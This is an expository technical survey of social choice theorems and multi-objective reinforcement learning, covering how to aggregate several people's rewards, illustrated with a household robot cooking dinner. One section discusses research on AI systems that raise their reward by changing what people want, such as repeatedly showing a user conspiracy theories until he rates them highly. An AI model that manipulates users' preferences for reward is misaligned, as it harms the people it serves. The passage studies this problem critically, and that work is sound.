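- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if two profiles give everyone the same utilities for $x$ and $y$, the reward function ranks $x$ and $y$ the same way in both.
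- Invariance: the ranking stays the same if we multiply everyone's utilities by one positive number and add a separate constant to each person's.
- Anonymity: the ranking stays the same if people exchange utility functions.

Kulkarni and Neth's theorem is that these axioms hold exactly when the reward function ranks alternatives by total utility in every profile:

$$R(U,x)\ge R(U,y)\iff\sum_i U_i(x)\ge\sum_i U_i(y).$$

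The reward function must cover every conceivable profile, although only finitely many can occur, because the axioms also compare profiles that may never arise.

Kulkarni and Neth also claim that the condition is equivalent to $R(U,x)=f\big(\sum_i U_i(x)\big)$ for some strictly increasing function $f$. Their proof doesn't establish this equivalence, which is false.

### A characterisation without lotteries

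The theorem adapts a result from d'Aspremont and Gevers's *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977) rather than Harsanyi's theorem. It involves no lotteries and doesn't require anyone to satisfy the vNM axioms.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose one alternative gives Alice 5 and Bob 1, written (5, 1), and another gives them (2, 4). Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives together imply that only these numbers matter, not which alternatives they belong to. By anonymity, (5, 1) is as good as (1, 5). Subtracting 1 from Alice's utility and 4 from Bob's turns (1, 5) into (0, 1) and (2, 4) into (1, 0), which are equally good by anonymity. By invariance, the subtraction doesn't affect the comparison, so (1, 5) is as good as (2, 4), and the original alternatives are equally good. If the first alternative gave Alice 6 instead of 5, Pareto would make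 it better.

D'Aspremont and Gevers assume strong Pareto and at least three alternatives. Kulkarni and Neth leave out both conditions, which are easy to add, but the theorem fails without them. Their Pareto axiom applies only when everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, so a reward function could rank alternatives by total utility, break every tie alphabetically and still satisfy all four axioms. With only two alternatives, majority rule also satisfies the axioms.

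The invariance axiom has the same role as independence in Harsanyi's theorem. D'Aspremont and Mongin prove that the two are equivalent for any social ranking that depends only on people's utilities. Mixing two options with the same third option multiplies everyone's utilities by the same probability and adds a constant for each person, and under the invariance axiom this change doesn't affect the ranking. D'Aspremont and Gevers use a different invariance axiom, for a planner who can compare people's levels of utility but not their gains, and show that adding two further conditions leads to leximin, a rule that gives absolute priority to the worst-off.

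As in Mongin's version of Harsanyi's theorem, the equal weights mean little unless Alice's and Bob's utilities have a common unit. But this result establishes less about the social scale than Harsanyi's theorem does. Harsanyi's social utility is a vNM utility, so its expected value is meaningful. The four axioms here only determine a ranking of sure alternatives within each profile. That ranking isn't enough for a planner in an MDP, who has to average rewards and add them up over time.

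### The same rankings with a different plan

Suppose that each night the robot cooks pasta, curry or soup. Alice and Bob both prefer pasta at first, but eating curry once gives them a permanent taste for it. The table shows the sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities.

| Profile | Pasta | Curry | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tastes | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |
| After a curry | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0 |

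If the reward is total utility and the discount factor is 0.9, pasta every night is worth 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60. Curry every night gives a reward of 2 tonight and 8 on each later night, so it is worth 2 + 0.9 × 8/(1 − 0.9) = 74. The robot therefore cooks curry.

Now consider the reward function

$$R(U,x)=\sum_i U_i(x)+g(U),$$

where $g(U)$ is a number that depends only on the profile. Within any profile, $g$ adds the same amount to every dish, so it can't affect the ranking, and all four axioms still hold. Let $g$ be 0 for the original tastes and −3 after a curry. Later curries now earn 5 each, and curry every night is worth only 2 + 0.9 × 50 = 47. The robot cooks pasta.

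This reward is not a function of total utility, because a total of 2 gets a reward of 2 before the first curry and −1 after it. In this example, some increasing $f$ of total utility would still give the same optimal policy. But suppose that curry has a total of 6 from the start, the same as pasta. Curry is then better under every strictly increasing $f$, because it gives the same reward as pasta tonight and more on every later night. Under $g$, pasta is still better, by 60 to 51. So Kulkarni and Neth's further theorem, that the optimal policies are those that maximise the expected discounted sum of $f$ applied to total utility, is also false.

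Even if we assumed the formula with $f$, we still could not determine what to cook. In the original example, let $f$ turn totals of 2, 6 and 8 into rewards of 0, 6 and 6.5. This $f$ ranks the dishes correctly in both profiles, but curry every night is now worth 0.9 × 65 = 58.5, slightly less than pasta.

The axioms compare dishes within one profile, but planning requires comparing rewards across profiles. Under the invariance axiom, $g$ has no meaning. If we subtract 3 from all of Alice's utilities after the curry, her pasta, curry and soup get −2, 1 and −3. These numbers express the same preferences with the same strengths, so the axiom requires the same ranking of the dishes. But the total for curry falls from 8 to 5, and the robot goes back to pasta. To plan, the robot needs to know whether Alice is better off eating curry as a curry lover than eating pasta as a pasta lover, and the axioms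 do not determine this.

If dinner had no effect on tastes, $g$ would add the same amount to the value of every policy, so it would not change which policy is optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that adding the difference in a "potential" $\Phi$ between the next state and the current one never changes the optimal policy in any MDP, and that other additions may. With discounting, the difference is $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) defines it. No potential produces the $g$ in the example. Since $g$ adds nothing to either pasta or curry under the original tastes, $\Phi$ would have to be 0 in both profiles, and then $g$ would also have to be 0 after the curry.

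Filling the gap requires ranking combinations of what people get and what they want. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma (2009), in *Universal Social Orderings*, propose such a ranking because the standard tools of social choice can't assess policies that affect people's preferences. Their ranking would cover both "pasta for pasta lovers" and "curry for curry lovers". It needs further ethical assumptions, and the ones they choose lead to versions of leximin rather than to total utility. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2025), in *Universal social welfare orderings and risk*, add uncertainty about what people will prefer, and find that minimal fairness, social rationality and Pareto for prospects then conflict. One of their solutions is to accept vNM utilities as the basis for comparing people even when there is no risk, which is close to Harsanyi's position.

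### Pareto tonight or Pareto for the whole plan

Alice and Bob both prefer pasta on the first night, yet a robot that maximises discounted total utility cooks curry. Parkes and Procaccia would forbid this, because they apply the Pareto axiom separately to the policy's choice in each preference profile. If everyone now prefers pasta to curry, the robot must not choose curry. A policy that maximises reward may break such axioms, and they think it may then be undesirable as a way of making group decisions. They therefore give every forbidden action a reward of minus infinity to find the best policy that obeys the axiom.

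Their main contribution is to make this computable for large groups. With ten people and three alternatives, there are about 60 million possible profiles of rankings. If everyone's preferences change according to the same probabilities, and the reward doesn't depend on who holds which ranking, the state only needs to record how many people hold each of the six rankings, which reduces the number of states to 3,003.

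Kulkarni and Neth apply Pareto to the reward function instead. Pasta gets a higher reward than curry tonight, as their axiom requires, but the policy also takes later nights into account. They grant that the step-by-step version may be compelling for a series of votes, but think it is not for maximising long-run welfare.

They are right about ordinary investments. Suppose that tastes never change, and that the robot can spend tonight repairing the oven. Alice and Bob would then each get a utility of 1 tonight instead of 3, but every later pasta would be worth 4 to each of them. Each values the plan with the repair at 1 + 0.9 × 40 = 37 and the plan without it at 30. The robot should therefore repair the oven if Pareto applies to whole policies, but not if it applies to tonight's choice alone. The step-by-step axiom seems plainly wrong here, unless people's rankings of tonight's options already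 take the consequences into account.

Curry is harder to defend, although the plan earns the same total rewards as the repair. If we apply the original tastes to every night, pasta every night is worth 60 and curry every night 20. If we apply the later tastes, pasta is worth 20 and curry 80. So Alice and Bob, as they are tonight, unanimously reject the whole curry plan, not just the first dinner. Kulkarni and Neth's defence doesn't distinguish this case from the oven repair. Their model doesn't either, because its states record only people's utilities, and a repaired oven and a new taste both appear as changes in those utilities.

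### Gaining by changing what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the same problem for a single person whose preferences an AI system can influence. In one of their examples, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later showing at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, its best policy over any period longer than two steps is to show him conspiracy theories every time.

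They also prove a more general result for deterministic problems with two possible sets of preferences and no way back from the second to the first. If a higher average reward is possible after the change than without it, every optimal policy brings about the change when the period is long enough. In the dinner example without discounting, curry and pasta each earn a total of 18 over three nights. Over four nights, curry earns 26 and pasta 24.

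A planner that sums utilities can increase its reward even when nobody's preferences change in the sense of the invariance axiom. Suppose a certain dish would permanently raise all of Alice's utilities by 5. She would rank everything as before, with the same strength of preference, but the planner's reward would be 5 higher at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, this increase is worth 0.9 × 5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 today, so the planner would accept a loss of up to 45 tonight to serve the dish. The higher numbers seem to benefit Alice only if they reflect a real increase in her well-being.

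Using the original preferences throughout would stop the robot from cooking curry, but it can also lead the system to keep people from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the optimal policy keeps him one and persuades him back if he ever changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including this one, and find that each either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical.

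The most cautious of them is a Pareto test across all the preferences a person could come to have. A policy passes if, under every possible set of preferences, the whole policy scores at least as well as the system doing nothing. The system then picks a Pareto-efficient policy among those that pass. If "doing nothing" means pasta every night, every plan that includes a curry fails under the original tastes. Carroll and colleagues concede that in many settings doing nothing may be the only policy that passes.

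They also point out that the same mathematical problem can describe both influence we would welcome and influence we would condemn. Few people mind acquiring a taste for curry, but the table would be the same if the robot offered conspiracy videos instead. So the robot probably couldn't determine which changes to bring about from axioms about utilities alone. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose judging how people's preferences develop, for instance by whether people endorse the changes on reflection and whether the system manipulated them. By that standard, it matters more whether Alice and Bob would be glad to become curry lovers than whether curry raises the total.

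## Several reward functions with one discount factor

Now suppose dinner doesn't change what Alice and Bob like, and each of them has a Markovian reward function. If the robot follows a policy $\pi$ from the start, Alice gets an expected return $J_1(\pi)$ and Bob gets $J_2(\pi)$. The robot's designer has some rule for trading off these two numbers, such as "add them" or "look only at the lower one". Standard learning algorithms need a single reward function, so the designer would like to turn the rule into one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that if everyone has the same discount factor, this is possible only when the rule is a weighted sum.

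### The theorem

Skalse and Abate call the designer's rule an objective. It takes the functions $J_1,\dots,J_k$ of $k$ people and returns a complete ranking of all policies, including those that choose actions at random. A reward function $R$ expresses the objective if its expected return $J(\pi)$ ranks all policies in the same order while the states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor stay the same. Computer scientists use the term scalarisation for replacing several reward functions with one.

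The theorem says that if any Markovian reward function expresses the objective, then so does

$$R(s,a)=w_1R_1(s,a)+\dots+w_kR_k(s,a)$$

for some weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$.

Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking of policies to match, not just the best policy. In a complex environment, a learning algorithm rarely finds the best policy, so it needs a reward function that correctly compares the policies it does find.

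Their definition leaves out an assumption that the proof needs. Read literally, it allows a rule that ranks policies by how little electricity they use, regardless of Alice's and Bob's rewards. A reward for saving electricity expresses this rule, but a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's rewards usually doesn't. The proof excludes such rules by assuming that $J(\pi)$ depends only on $J_1(\pi),\dots,J_k(\pi)$. This assumption amounts to Pareto indifference, which again allows zero and negative weights.

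### Counting visits

The proof describes each policy by its occupancy measure, which lists the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each state:

$$m_\pi(s,a)=p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2p_2(s,a)+\dots,$$

where $p_n(s,a)$ is the probability that after $n$ steps the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$.

Suppose that every evening the robot cooks either Alice's favourite dish or Bob's. There is only one state. Alice gets a reward of 1 from her dish and 0 from Bob's, Bob gets the reverse, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5. If the robot tosses a fair coin every evening, the occupancy measure's entry for Alice's dish is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1, and the entry for Bob's is the same. We can write this measure as (1, 1). If the robot always cooks Alice's dish, the measure is (2, 0). The entries of an occupancy measure always add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$,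 which is 2 here.

To get a person's expected return, multiply each entry by that person's reward and add up the results:

$$J_i(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}m_\pi(s,a)\,R_i(s,a).$$

A policy's return is linear in its occupancy measure, although the measure can depend on the policy in a complicated way. Because Alice and Bob discount at the same rate, the same measure can be used to compute both of their returns.

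In the dinner example, the possible measures form the line segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Skalse and Abate's earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that in general the measures lie in a flat space with $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions, if the agent can reach every state. A stationary policy has the same number of free probabilities, since the probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1.

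### The proof

Suppose a reward function $R$ expresses the objective. Start with a policy that takes every action with positive probability in every state, and call its occupancy measure $x$. We can change its action probabilities slightly and still have a policy. The 2022 paper proves that a small enough step from $x$ in any direction within the flat space therefore leads to the occupancy measure of another policy.

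If a direction $d$ leaves everyone's return unchanged, then for each person $i$, the changes in visits, multiplied by that person's rewards, add up to zero, that is, $R_i\cdot d=0$. A small step in this direction leads to a policy that everyone finds as good as the first. By Pareto indifference, the objective ranks the two policies equally, so $R\cdot d=0$ as well.

This means that $R\cdot d$ is zero whenever $R_1\cdot d,\dots,R_k\cdot d$ are all zero. By a standard result in linear algebra, it must then be a weighted sum of them, with the same weights for every direction. The difference in $J$ between any two policies is therefore the weighted sum of the differences in $J_1,\dots,J_k$, and

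$$J(\pi)=w_1J_1(\pi)+\dots+w_kJ_k(\pi)+b.$$

The constant $b$ doesn't affect the ranking, so the weighted sum of the rewards also expresses the objective. Hänni's proof of Harsanyi's theorem uses a similar idea, but with a change in the probabilities of outcomes rather than in the number of visits.

The proof in Skalse and Abate's appendix needs two small repairs. It lets $x$ be the measure of any policy and then takes a small step from $x$, which isn't always possible when $x$ is on the edge of the set. For example, a robot that always cooks Alice's dish can't cook it more often. Starting from a policy that uses every action avoids the problem. The appendix also leaves out $b$. If Alice and Bob get no reward from anything and $R$ is always 1, then $J$ is 2 for every policy and every weighted sum is 0, although both rank all policies equally.

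How much the theorem restricts the choice of $R$ depends on the number of people. A robot with ten states and four actions has a 30-dimensional space of occupancy measures. If it serves 30 people, and nobody's expected return is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant, every Markovian reward function ranks policies the same way as some weighted sum of the people's expected returns. Similarly, in Harsanyi's theorem, every social utility function is a weighted sum when there are few outcomes and many people. Even for this robot, Skalse and Abate's theorem excludes objectives that no Markovian reward can express.

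### Trajectories and lotteries

Skalse and Abate compare their result with Harsanyi's theorem by treating trajectories as outcomes and returns as utilities. They argue that their theorem doesn't simply follow from his, because he assumed finitely many outcomes and considered every lottery over them. Even a robot that knows only two dishes has infinitely many possible trajectories, and its policies produce only some of the lotteries over them. For example, if it tosses a new coin every evening, it can't produce an even chance of "Alice's dish forever" and "Bob's dish forever".

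Later versions of Harsanyi's theorem by Fishburn and by Coulhon and Mongin allow infinitely many outcomes, so the infinite number of trajectories isn't a serious obstacle. But the theorem's conclusion can fail when some lotteries are unavailable. In the concert example, suppose that society could choose only among the four sure outcomes. No two of them leave both Ann and Bob indifferent, so Pareto indifference would never apply, and social utilities of 0, 1, 1 and 3 would be acceptable even though they are not a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

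In an MDP, the missing lotteries do not matter. Tossing a coin once to choose between "Alice's dish forever" and "Bob's dish forever" gives an occupancy measure of (1, 1), halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2). A new toss every evening gives the same measure, and expected returns depend only on this measure. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) uses the general fact that stationary policies can achieve every combination of expected returns that any policy can. These combinations form a convex set, so the general version of Harsanyi's theorem applies. Skalse and Abate's theorem therefore seems closer to Harsanyi's than they suggest, because it mainly adds a fact about policies.

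### Helping whoever is worse off

A designer who cares about fairness might use the max-min objective, which ranks policies by the lower of the two expected returns. In the dinner example, it gives the following scores to policies that choose Alice's dish with the same probability every evening.

| Chance of Alice's dish | Alice's return | Bob's return | Lower return | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
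| 0% | 0 | 2 | 0 | $2w_2$ |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | $0.5w_1+1.5w_2$ |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | $w_1+w_2$ |
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 0 | $2w_1$ |

The fair coin should rank above both policies that always cook the same dish. But its weighted sum, $w_1+w_2$, is the average of their weighted sums, $2w_1$ and $2w_2$, so it can't exceed both. With equal weights, the fair coin is optimal, but so is every other policy.

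The max-min objective violates independence, because it ranks "Alice's dish always" and "Bob's dish always" equally but ranks an even mixture of them higher. Diamond's supporters want the same pattern when a coin decides who gets a single prize. Skalse and Abate treat this violation as a limitation of reward functions, while Harsanyi would have treated it as an objection to max-min. The theorem is compatible with both views, since it shows only that no reward function on the same states can represent max-min.

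A reward function can sometimes express max-min even if no single person's return is the lowest under every policy. Skalse and Abate state that this is impossible, which is slightly too strong. Suppose Bob's rewards are always double Alice's, and returns can be positive or negative. Alice's return is lower when both are positive, and Bob's is lower when both are negative. But the lower return always rises when Alice's does, so Alice's reward function expresses the objective.

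Weighted sums also fail to express objectives with thresholds in the dinner example. As the chance of Alice's dish goes from 0% to 100%, every weighted sum rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same. Suppose the designer wants as many people as possible to have a return of at least 0.8. Both do if the chance is between 40% and 60%, and only one does otherwise, so the score goes up and then down again. Or suppose the designer wants to raise Alice's return until it reaches 0.5, and then to maximise Bob's return while keeping Alice's at 0.5 or more. Policies then get better as the chance rises to 25% and worse beyond it. A single reward function can express such objectives only in special cases, for example if every policy meets all the thresholds.

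A lexicographic objective puts Alice's return first and uses Bob's only to break ties. With two dishes, policies that tie for Alice also tie for Bob, so Alice's reward function is enough. If the robot can also serve leftovers, which give neither of them any reward, Alice is indifferent between leftovers and Bob's dish, so Bob's reward function needs a positive weight to break the tie. Suppose Alice's weight is 1,000 and Bob's is 1. Always cooking Bob's dish has a weighted return of 2. Serving leftovers but cooking Alice's dish with a chance of 1 in 2,000 each evening has a weighted return of only 1, although it is better for Alice and should rank higher. Increasing Alice's weight doesn't help, because the same problem arises with a smaller chance.

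If the robot had to cook the same thing every evening, weights of 2 and 1 would be enough, because they give its three options scores of 4, 2 and 0, which is the correct order. The objective becomes impossible to express only when the ranking includes policies that randomise.

### Before or after taking the expectation

Many designers prefer to keep a nonlinear objective and do without a single reward function on the original states, so they have to decide when to apply the nonlinear function. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) compares the options. Let $G$ be the list of everyone's returns along one trajectory, and let $u$ be the nonlinear function, which turns such a list into a single number. A designer can apply $u$ to the expected returns, which gives $u(\mathbb{E}[G])$, or apply it to each trajectory's returns and then take the expectation, which gives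 $\mathbb{E}[u(G)]$. Researchers call these "scalarised expected returns" and "expected scalarised returns". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* calls them "outer" and "inner" objectives.

If $u$ is a weighted sum, the two are equal, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. If $u$ is the lower return, they can be very different:

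| Plan | Expected returns of Alice and Bob | Lower expected return | Expected lower return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's dish every evening | 2 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One coin toss decides the dish for every evening | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A new coin toss every evening | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Alice's dish tonight, Bob's every later evening | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a single coin toss, one person always ends up with nothing. With a new toss every evening, Alice's return is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and Bob's is 2 minus hers, so the lower return averages 0.5. Under the last plan, which doesn't involve chance, Alice gets 1 tonight and Bob gets 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 later.

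Each method violates a different assumption of Harsanyi's theorem. The lower expected return ranks the last three plans as equally good. It satisfies Pareto indifference but violates independence. The expected lower return is the expectation of a function of trajectories, so it satisfies the vNM axioms for lotteries over trajectories. But it violates Pareto indifference, because it does not rank the last three plans as equally good even though Alice and Bob are each indifferent between them. It still respects unanimity about single trajectories, and some philosophers and economists accept Pareto only for such sure outcomes.

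Mertens and colleagues base the choice on how often the plan will run. A company that processes thousands of videos a day can care about its average costs and delays, so it can apply $u$ to expected returns. A patient who will go through a treatment only once should care about how good each possible result would be. Alice and Bob will also live through only one series of dinners. A coin toss could make their expected returns equal and still leave Bob with years of Alice's favourite dish, so the expected value of the lower return seems the better choice if fairness is the aim.

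A third option is to apply $u$ to each evening's rewards and add up the results. In the dinner example, max-min can't distinguish between plans this way, because one person gets nothing each evening and every plan scores 0. But Mertens and colleagues argue that some problems need all three methods at once. For example, if a company assigns workers to tasks that involve toxic substances, a large dose on one day, a high total over a month and a high average over many months can each do harm. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) proposes objectives that apply one function to each trajectory's returns and another to the resulting expectations.

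If the designer uses a concave function of expected returns, such as the lower of the two, Kim and colleagues show that planning becomes a convex optimisation problem. The algorithm searches over occupancy measures, with constraints that ensure each one belongs to a real policy. To recover the policy, it divides the visits to each action by the total visits to the state. In the dinner example, the best measure is (1, 1), which gives each dish a chance of one half. Random choice is often necessary because, as *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, stochastic policies can achieve combinations of returns that deterministic ones cannot.

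Skalse and Abate explain the failure of max-min differently, suggesting that the best action may depend on how much each person has already received, whereas some stationary policy is always optimal for a Markovian reward. This explanation doesn't fit their own version of max-min, which uses expected returns. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that randomised stationary policies are enough for Pareto optimality when everyone has the same discount factor. The robot already reaches the maximum of 1 by tossing a coin every evening. The explanation does fit the expected lower return, for which the robot needs memory.

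### Remembering what each person has had

Suppose the robot follows the last plan and cooks Alice's dish tonight. Tomorrow it faces the same state. If it considers only future dinners, the smaller of Alice's and Bob's returns is 0 under "Bob's dish from now on" and again 1 under "Alice's dish now, Bob's from then on". If it breaks ties the same way every evening, it will cook Alice's dish forever. A society that tosses Diamond's coin again after every toss is dynamically inconsistent in the same way.

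The usual solution is to include each person's accumulated reward in the state. Tomorrow's state then records that Alice has received 1 and Bob 0, so the robot keeps to its plan.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example in which the agent needs the memory because the first rewards are random. In the first step, the agent receives either (4, 0) or (0, 4), with equal probability. In the second step, it chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4). The designer wants to maximise the expected value of the lower of the two returns. An agent that remembers the first step can always choose the opposite rewards, so its lower return is always 4. An agent that sees only the current state repeats the first rewards half of the time, which leaves one return at 0, so its lower return averages 2.

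With the larger state, a single reward function is possible again. Kim and colleagues define the reward for each step as the amount by which it increases $u$. If $c$ is the list of accumulated rewards and $r$ is the list of rewards for the current step, the new reward is

$$u(c+r)-u(c).$$

In Vamplew and Foale's example, the first step earns 0, because one of the two totals is still zero. The second step earns 4 if the agent evens out the totals and 0 otherwise. The rewards along a trajectory always add up to its final $u$, so maximising their expected sum maximises $\mathbb{E}[u(G)]$. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, which requires the single reward function to use the original states.

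This is difficult because there may be a huge number of possible totals. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give an algorithm for this problem and prove how close it comes to the best policy. Their first example is a taxi that has time for only a few rides and can achieve returns of (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) for two neighbourhoods. The option (1, 1) has the highest product of returns, but no positive weights give it the highest weighted sum. To match (0, 2), the first neighbourhood would need at least as much weight as the second, and to match (3, 0), the second would need at least twice as much as the first.

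Their algorithm works backwards from the end. Let $W$ be the nonlinear function, $c$ the list of accumulated rewards, $T$ the total number of steps and $t$ the number of steps left. When no steps are left, the value is $W(c)$. Before that, it is

$$V(s,c,t)=\max_a\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\;V\big(s',\;c+\gamma^{T-t}R(s,a),\;t-1\big).$$

This is a Bellman equation that puts the rewards into the state instead of adding them to the value. The agent also needs to know the time, because the time determines how much the next reward counts and how many chances remain to even out the totals.

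To keep the number of states finite, Peng and colleagues round each total down to a multiple of some number $\alpha$. They prove that if $W$ is uniformly continuous, then for any margin of error there is an $\alpha$ small enough to bring the policy's expected $W$ within that margin of the best possible. The running time grows in proportion to

$$|S|^2\,|A|\,(T/\alpha)^d,$$

where $d$ is the number of people. This is manageable for large environments but not for large groups. With 100 steps and totals rounded to whole numbers, there are about 10,000 combinations of totals for two people and 10 billion for five. The guarantee also doesn't cover an objective that counts how many people reach a threshold, because a tiny change in one return can change the count.

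Peng and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulated taxi that serves several queues of passengers, using coarser rounding than the guarantee requires. With five queues, the worst-served queue got an average return of 1.7, while all four competing methods left at least one queue with nothing. With two queues, however, the worst-served queue got only 3.0, compared with an average of about 4.1 under a simpler method that switches at fixed intervals between the best policies for each queue.

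*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the states and rewards unchanged and replaces the discounted sum with another way of combining rewards over time, such as a discounted maximum.

Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with an ordinary reward function can stop observing rewards once it has finished learning, whereas an agent whose state includes accumulated rewards must keep observing them for as long as it operates. The household robot, for example, would have to find out every evening how much Alice and Bob enjoyed their dinner.

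The agent could estimate the rewards instead, but the estimates may not contain the information it needs. In Vamplew and Foale's example, the average reward for the first step is (2, 2), which doesn't show who is ahead, so the expected value of the lower return is again 2. Suppose the agent could also choose a safe route at the start that always leads to a total of (3, 3). An agent that can observe the rewards should refuse this route, because it can get a lower return of 4 without it, but an agent that has to rely on estimates should take it. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training the agent with the same estimates that it will use later.

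## Rewards learned from many people, and how to weight them

Harsanyi's theorem and Skalse and Abate's both lead to a weighted sum, but neither determines the weights. The household robot can't simply use equal weights, because the unit of each person's rewards is arbitrary. Suppose it has to choose between two policies with these expected returns:

| Policy | Alice | Bob | Sum | Sum if Bob's rewards are 10 times larger |
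|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Alice's dishes | 3 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Mostly Bob's dishes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 21 |

Both versions of Bob's rewards describe the same preferences, but if the robot weights Alice's and Bob's rewards equally, it cooks mostly Alice's dishes under the first version and mostly Bob's under the second.

Designers who add learned reward functions usually set the weight by hand. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of an assistant that has to book a flight for Alice and has two conflicting pieces of evidence about what she wants. She said that she wanted the shortest flight, so one reward function subtracts 9 for each hour and 1 for each dollar. In the past she usually took cheaper flights, so the other subtracts 1 for each hour and 9 for each dollar. If the assistant adds the second reward function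 to the first, the weight of the second determines which of the four available flights it books:

| Weight | Flight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | $9, 1 hour |
| 0.5 | $6, 2 hours |
| 1 | $2, 5 hours |
| 10 | $1, 9 hours |

Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the assistant to ask Alice, which works for one person. If the two reward functions belonged to Alice and Bob, each could describe its owner perfectly and the weight between them would still be undecided.

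Krasheninnikov and colleagues also propose a method that combines behaviour instead of rewards. It simulates an agent that pursues each of the two reward functions separately, mixes the two behaviours, and infers which reward functions would explain the mixture. Multiplying a reward function by 10 doesn't change which behaviour is best, so neither reward function should dominate just because its numbers are larger. In a small simulated kitchen, they set the reward for toast to 1 and varied the reward for cake from 0.01 to 0.7. Of the seven methods they compared, this one and a variant of it let the toast reward override the cake reward least often.

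### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

Another solution is to rescale everyone's utilities to the same range. Relative utilitarianism assigns utility 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best, then adds the utilities across people. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived this rule from axioms about preferences over lotteries.

Suppose that, over all the robot's policies, Alice's return ranges from 0 to 5 and Bob's from 0 to 2. Dividing each person's return by the length of their range and adding the results gives 3/5 + 1/2 = 1.1 for cooking mostly Alice's dishes and 1/5 + 2/2 = 1.2 for cooking mostly Bob's, so the robot cooks mostly Bob's. Multiplying Bob's rewards by 10 no longer changes its choice, because his range also becomes 10 times longer.

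*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that normalizing utilities prevents people from outweighing others by reporting extremely high utilities. Someone can still exaggerate by claiming that every policy except their favourite is as bad as the one they like least.

The rule also rests on the moral assumption that each person's move from their worst outcome to their best matters equally. If Alice barely notices what she eats and Bob cares a great deal about it, the rule still gives each of them a scale of length 1.

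Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use axioms to explain which options should set the ends of the scale. They require the social ranking to satisfy the vNM axioms, strong Pareto and anonymity, and they consider two limits on the information it may use. The "menu" is the set of available options.

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of the menu does not depend on what people think of options outside it.
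- Menu independence: removing an option from the menu does not change the ranking of the others.

Both limits come from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no rule for combining people's rankings satisfies a short list of plausible conditions. Arrow assumed menu independence without stating it. Peitler and Schlag's five conditions can't all be satisfied either. Suppose Alice prefers pasta to soup and soup to curry, while Bob prefers curry to pasta and pasta to soup. Together, the two limits mean that society's ranking of pasta and curry can depend only on how Alice and Bob rank those two dishes. They disagree, so if the names of the people and the dishes don't matter, pasta and curry must tie. Soup and curry must tie for the same reason. Pasta must then tie with soup, even though both people prefer pasta.

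Dhillon and Mertens avoided the contradiction chiefly by allowing the social ranking to respond to the intensity of preferences. Peitler and Schlag do it by slightly weakening one of the two limits. They call an option comparable to a set of others if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over that set. This means that nobody finds it better than the best option in the set or worse than the worst. They prove two theorems:

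| Limit kept in full | Limit that now covers only comparable options | What sets each person's 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Menu independence | Worst and best options on the menu |
| Menu independence | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Worst and best of all possible alternatives |

In each case, the five conditions hold if and only if society adds up the rescaled utilities. The theorems require at least $2n+4$ possible alternatives for $n$ people. With fewer than $2n+1$, other rules also satisfy the conditions.

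The proof starts from Harsanyi's weighted sum and, like Mongin's, uses anonymity to make the weights equal. If one option is best for Alice and worst for Bob, and another is the reverse, the two must tie by anonymity and the weakened limits, so Alice and Bob have equal weights. Society can add both options to the menu without changing how it ranks the rest, because neither extends anyone's range.

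### The menu or everything possible

Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from Pearce in which the two rules give different results. Someone must choose between two options for five children. Under the first, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Other outcomes are conceivable but not available, such as one of the first four dying while everyone else gets 1,001 toys.

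If only the two available options set the scale, each child gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other. With just two options, this rule is the same as majority voting, so the first option wins by 4 to 1.

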